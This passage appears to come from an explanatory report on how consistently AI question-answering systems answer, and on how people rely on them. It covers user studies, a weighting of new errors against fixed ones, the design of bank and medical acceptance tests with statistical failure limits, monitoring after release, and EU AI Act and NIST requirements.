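Explanations made people agree more with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones, so their reliance was better placed. (People agreed more often with wrong answers than right ones when Theta gave no support, probably because the questions had misleading answers that seemed plausible.)

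Most real systems are right more than half the time, which changes the comparison. If Theta had been right 90% of the time and people had behaved the same way, their accuracy would have been about 69% with sources alone and 74% with both. Sources help only if people open them, and 189 of the 308 participants never did. When Theta was wrong, only 37% of the people who opened a source gave the right answer.

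Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it didn't. The contradictions may have helped participants judge which answers to trust, but none of the right answers had a contradictory explanation, so we can't tell whether contradictions would have made participants doubt those too. Only three questions had contradictory explanations, and they may have differed from the others in other ways.

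*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) gave 604 people who did not use language models frequently right and wrong answers, each with and without contradictions. Agreement fell from 85% for consistent answers to 62% for contradictory ones, but participants' accuracy was almost the same (45.1% and 44.9%). Contradictions therefore made people rely on the AI less without helping them tell when it was wrong.

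With a more accurate system, contradictions would lead people to the wrong answer more often. Suppose the system is right 90% of the time, and people agree with 85% of its consistent answers and 62% of its contradictory ones, whether or not the answers are right. On questions with two options, people would then be right 78% of the time with consistent answers and 60% with contradictory ones. But contradictions also made participants more likely to want to ask a follow-up question (43% compared with 22%), and participants spent about 20 seconds longer on each contradictory answer. This extra caution may help if customers can easily check an answer or speak to someone.

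Both experiments tested contradictions within one answer. A customer who gets different answers on different days would notice a problem only if they remembered the first answer. *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust, Reliability* (2025) is closer to this situation because it showed people several answers to the same prompt. Five participants asked who invented the lightbulb, and some took agreement among the answers as a sign of accuracy.

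Showing customers that several runs agree can make them too confident. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with advice from an AI that used photos and technical specifications. Some participants saw the AI's separate conclusions from the photos and the specifications. The researchers chose the cars so that the final advice was right 75% of the time whether or not these conclusions agreed. Seeing the conclusions agree still made people follow the advice more, while seeing them disagree made no difference.

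If three searches by a bank's customer support system find the same outdated article, labelling the answer "confirmed by three searches" would make a wrong answer more persuasive. When answers disagree, the bank should probably send the question to a member of staff instead of showing the customer the disagreement and leaving them to work out what it means.

### Weighing new errors against improvements

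Almost any change to a system makes some right answers wrong, so a bank that refused every such negative flip could hardly ever improve its system. The bank has to decide how many it can accept. The case for accepting some is that keeping the old system also harms people. If the new version fixes 60 answers and breaks 50, keeping the old one means knowingly giving 60 wrong answers to avoid 50 others.

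The main objection is that a new error may do more harm than an old one. A customer who got the right notice period last month has no reason to check it again. Ning similarly distinguishes usefulness from compatibility, meaning whether a new version preserves behaviour that people and other software expect. If a bank's software stores answers or passes them to an automated process, a changed answer can cause trouble even when answers have improved on average.

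With *G* gains and *L* losses, and each loss counting *w* times as much as a gain, the net value is

$$V=G-wL$$

With 60 gains and 50 losses, the net benefit is +10 if gains and losses count equally and −40 if a loss counts double. The change is worthwhile only if *w*, the weight of a loss relative to a gain, is below 60/50, or 1.2. A change with 12 gains and 2 losses raises accuracy by the same amount but is worthwhile for any *w* below 6.

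The bank has to remove run-to-run variation before it uses this formula. If 40 of an unchanged system's answers go from wrong to right by chance and 40 go from right to wrong, counting losses double gives a score of −40, and the bank would reject a system that had not changed. If 40 of the gains and 40 of the losses in the earlier example are only noise, the real effect is 20 gains and 10 losses, and the score with double weighting rises from −40 to 0.

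A new error may not always deserve double weight, because the extra weight makes sense only for people or software that relied on the old answer. A patient who asks about a drug dose for the first time is no better off because the system answered correctly last month. For everyone who didn't rely on the old answer, the weight should depend on how much harm the wrong answer does and how many people receive it.

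Those differences can easily change the result. Suppose two of the 50 losses involve reporting fraud, and the bank thinks each does as much harm as 20 ordinary errors. The total becomes 60 − 48 − 40, or −28, even without extra weight for broken answers. The bank should also check who bears the losses. A new version might help customers who write clear questions but harm those who misspell words. The second group wouldn't think a higher average made up for this.

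The bank can often avoid the trade-off. If its test identifies the two fraud questions, it can fix the relevant articles or send those questions to staff, and still release the other improvements.

### Setting up an acceptance test

The bank uses an acceptance test to decide whether a system is ready to release. It should choose the test's questions, limits and marking rules before it sees any results, because it's tempting to loosen a limit that the system has just failed to meet.

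The first step is to sort real customer questions by how much harm a wrong answer could do. The table gives a possible plan for a bank, with example limits, and similar questions for a medical system. The last column shows the most questions the system can fail while still leaving the bank 95% confident that the true failure rate is no higher than the limit, up to rounding.

| Risk | Bank | Medical system | Limit on failure rate | Test questions | Failures allowed |
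|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Fraud, missed mortgage payments | Drug doses and interactions | 1% | 300 | 0 |
| Medium | Fees, notice periods | Preparing for a blood test | 5% | 300 | 8 |
| Low | Branch facilities | Clinic parking | 10% | 200 | 12 |

Eight failures out of 300 is 2.7%, but a system with a true failure rate close to 5% could produce that result by chance. The bank therefore can't allow 15 failures, even though 15 is 5% of 300.

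Next, the bank chooses perturbations that resemble what will happen in use. It might run each high-risk question ten times:

- twice with nothing changed
- four times with different wordings, including a short one and a misspelled one
- twice with the documents in a different order
- twice with a misleading article added.

A question fails if any of its ten answers is wrong. For a release decision, it doesn't matter whether the wording or ordinary variation caused the error, because customers will encounter both kinds. For medium- and low-risk questions, the bank could test one realistic wording twice, counting only the first run and using the second to estimate the noise floor. It should also run separate directional tests.

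Requiring ten right answers out of ten is strict. In the Adobe system that Gupta and colleagues tested, the share of questions that succeeded in every run was well below the average success rate. They also point out that a system can answer correctly from a different page, or find the right page and still answer wrongly. The bank should therefore mark the answers rather than rely on whether the system found the right page. People should mark the answers to high-risk questions, and software can save them time by grouping identical answers.

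Suppose 12 of the bank's 300 high-risk questions fail. Seven get a wrong answer every time because an article is missing or out of date, so staff add or update the articles. The other five, all about frozen accounts, get different answers on different runs, so the bank decides to send every question about frozen accounts to staff. It also checks that the software recognises reworded versions, because a rule that matches only the five test questions would miss almost all customers' questions about frozen accounts.

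The bank now needs 300 new questions, because it has just fixed the 12 failures it knew about and the old questions would make the system look better than it is. The system passes the second test, in which 15 questions go to staff and it answers the other 285 correctly in every run.

If the second test had found a failure, the bank couldn't keep drawing new questions until it got a perfect result. A system that fails on 1% of questions has about a 5% chance of passing one such test, but a 22% chance of passing at least one of five. The bank should limit the number of attempts in advance, or use more questions each time.

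A medical system needs an extra check because referring a question to a person can also be dangerous. If a patient describes chest pain and waits an hour for a reply, the referral has failed. The test should count slow or missing referrals as failures and include urgent questions for which the right answer is to call for emergency help.

### What 300 questions without a failure can prove

A perfect result doesn't mean that the system never fails. If it fails on a share *p* of questions, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent questions is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%:

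$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

For 300 questions, *p* is 0.0099, or about 1%. If customers ask 20,000 high-risk questions a month, the bank could still give wrong answers to about 200 of them.

| Highest failure rate the bank will accept | Questions needed with no failures | Questions needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
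| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

A hospital that wants to show that errors about drug doses affect fewer than one question in 1,000 would need to test the system on about 3,000 questions without a single failure. Few hospitals will have that many good test questions on one topic, so it may be more realistic to have a pharmacist approve every answer.

The calculation is valid only if the questions are independent and represent what people will ask. If the 300 answers come from ten runs of 30 questions, and each question always succeeds or always fails, the limit is 9.5%. If the 300 questions draw on 60 articles, and all the questions about an article succeed or fail together, the limit is almost 5%.

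Marking errors also matter more when the limit is strict. A judge that misses one wrong answer in ten could make a test with one failure look perfect.

### Watching the system after release

The test result applies only to the version and conditions the bank tested. The bank should save the versions of the model, prompt and document index so it can return to them, and repeat the test before changing any of them. Ning recommends checking compatibility as well as usefulness whenever the index changes, but has not tested whether this leads to better releases.

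A provider can also change a rented model without warning, so the bank should rerun a fixed set of questions regularly. Suppose it asks 300 questions every week and compares the answers with saved ones. If the noise floor is 5%, about 15 answers will differ even when the system hasn't changed. Twenty-five or more answers would differ by chance in only about one week in a hundred, so 25 is a reasonable threshold for investigating. Any wrong answer to a high-risk question deserves immediate attention, even if few answers have changed overall.

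A fixed set of test questions won't include new kinds of questions, so staff should also read a random sample of real conversations each week. The sample should include some in which the customer seemed satisfied, because people who receive a convincing wrong answer may not complain.

For the highest-risk topics, the system could also answer each customer's question three times with different searches and send the question to staff if the answers differ. Results from Soudani and colleagues suggest that this would catch many errors but not all.

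### What the law and official guidance require

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be appropriately accurate and robust, and to perform consistently in both respects throughout their lifecycle. They must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Developers must state the system's accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use.

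The article sets no numerical limit on errors or changed answers, and it doesn't define consistency as agreement between answers to the same question. So a system that is 80% accurate every month could arguably perform consistently even if it gets different questions wrong each time. However, Article 9 requires developers to test high-risk systems against measures and probability thresholds they have set in advance to suit the system's purpose. These could include negative-flip rates and limits for each risk group, although the Act doesn't mention either.

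These duties don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

Many question-answering systems will fall outside both groups. The list includes assessing people's creditworthiness and triaging emergency patients, but a bank's chatbot that only explains how to close a savings account would probably not be high-risk. The bank would then have no duties under Article 15, though giving customers wrong information could still break other laws.

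In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also defines reliability and robustness in its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (2023). Reliability is the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. Robustness is the ability to maintain a level of performance in a variety of circumstances. NIST adds that a robust system should limit harm to people when it operates in an unexpected setting.

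These definitions fit the acceptance test quite well, since repeated runs test reliability under fixed conditions and perturbations test robustness. But NIST doesn't set a pass mark either. It leaves each organisation to decide how much risk it can tolerate, so a bank following the framework still has to decide whether a 1% failure rate on questions about fraud is low enough.
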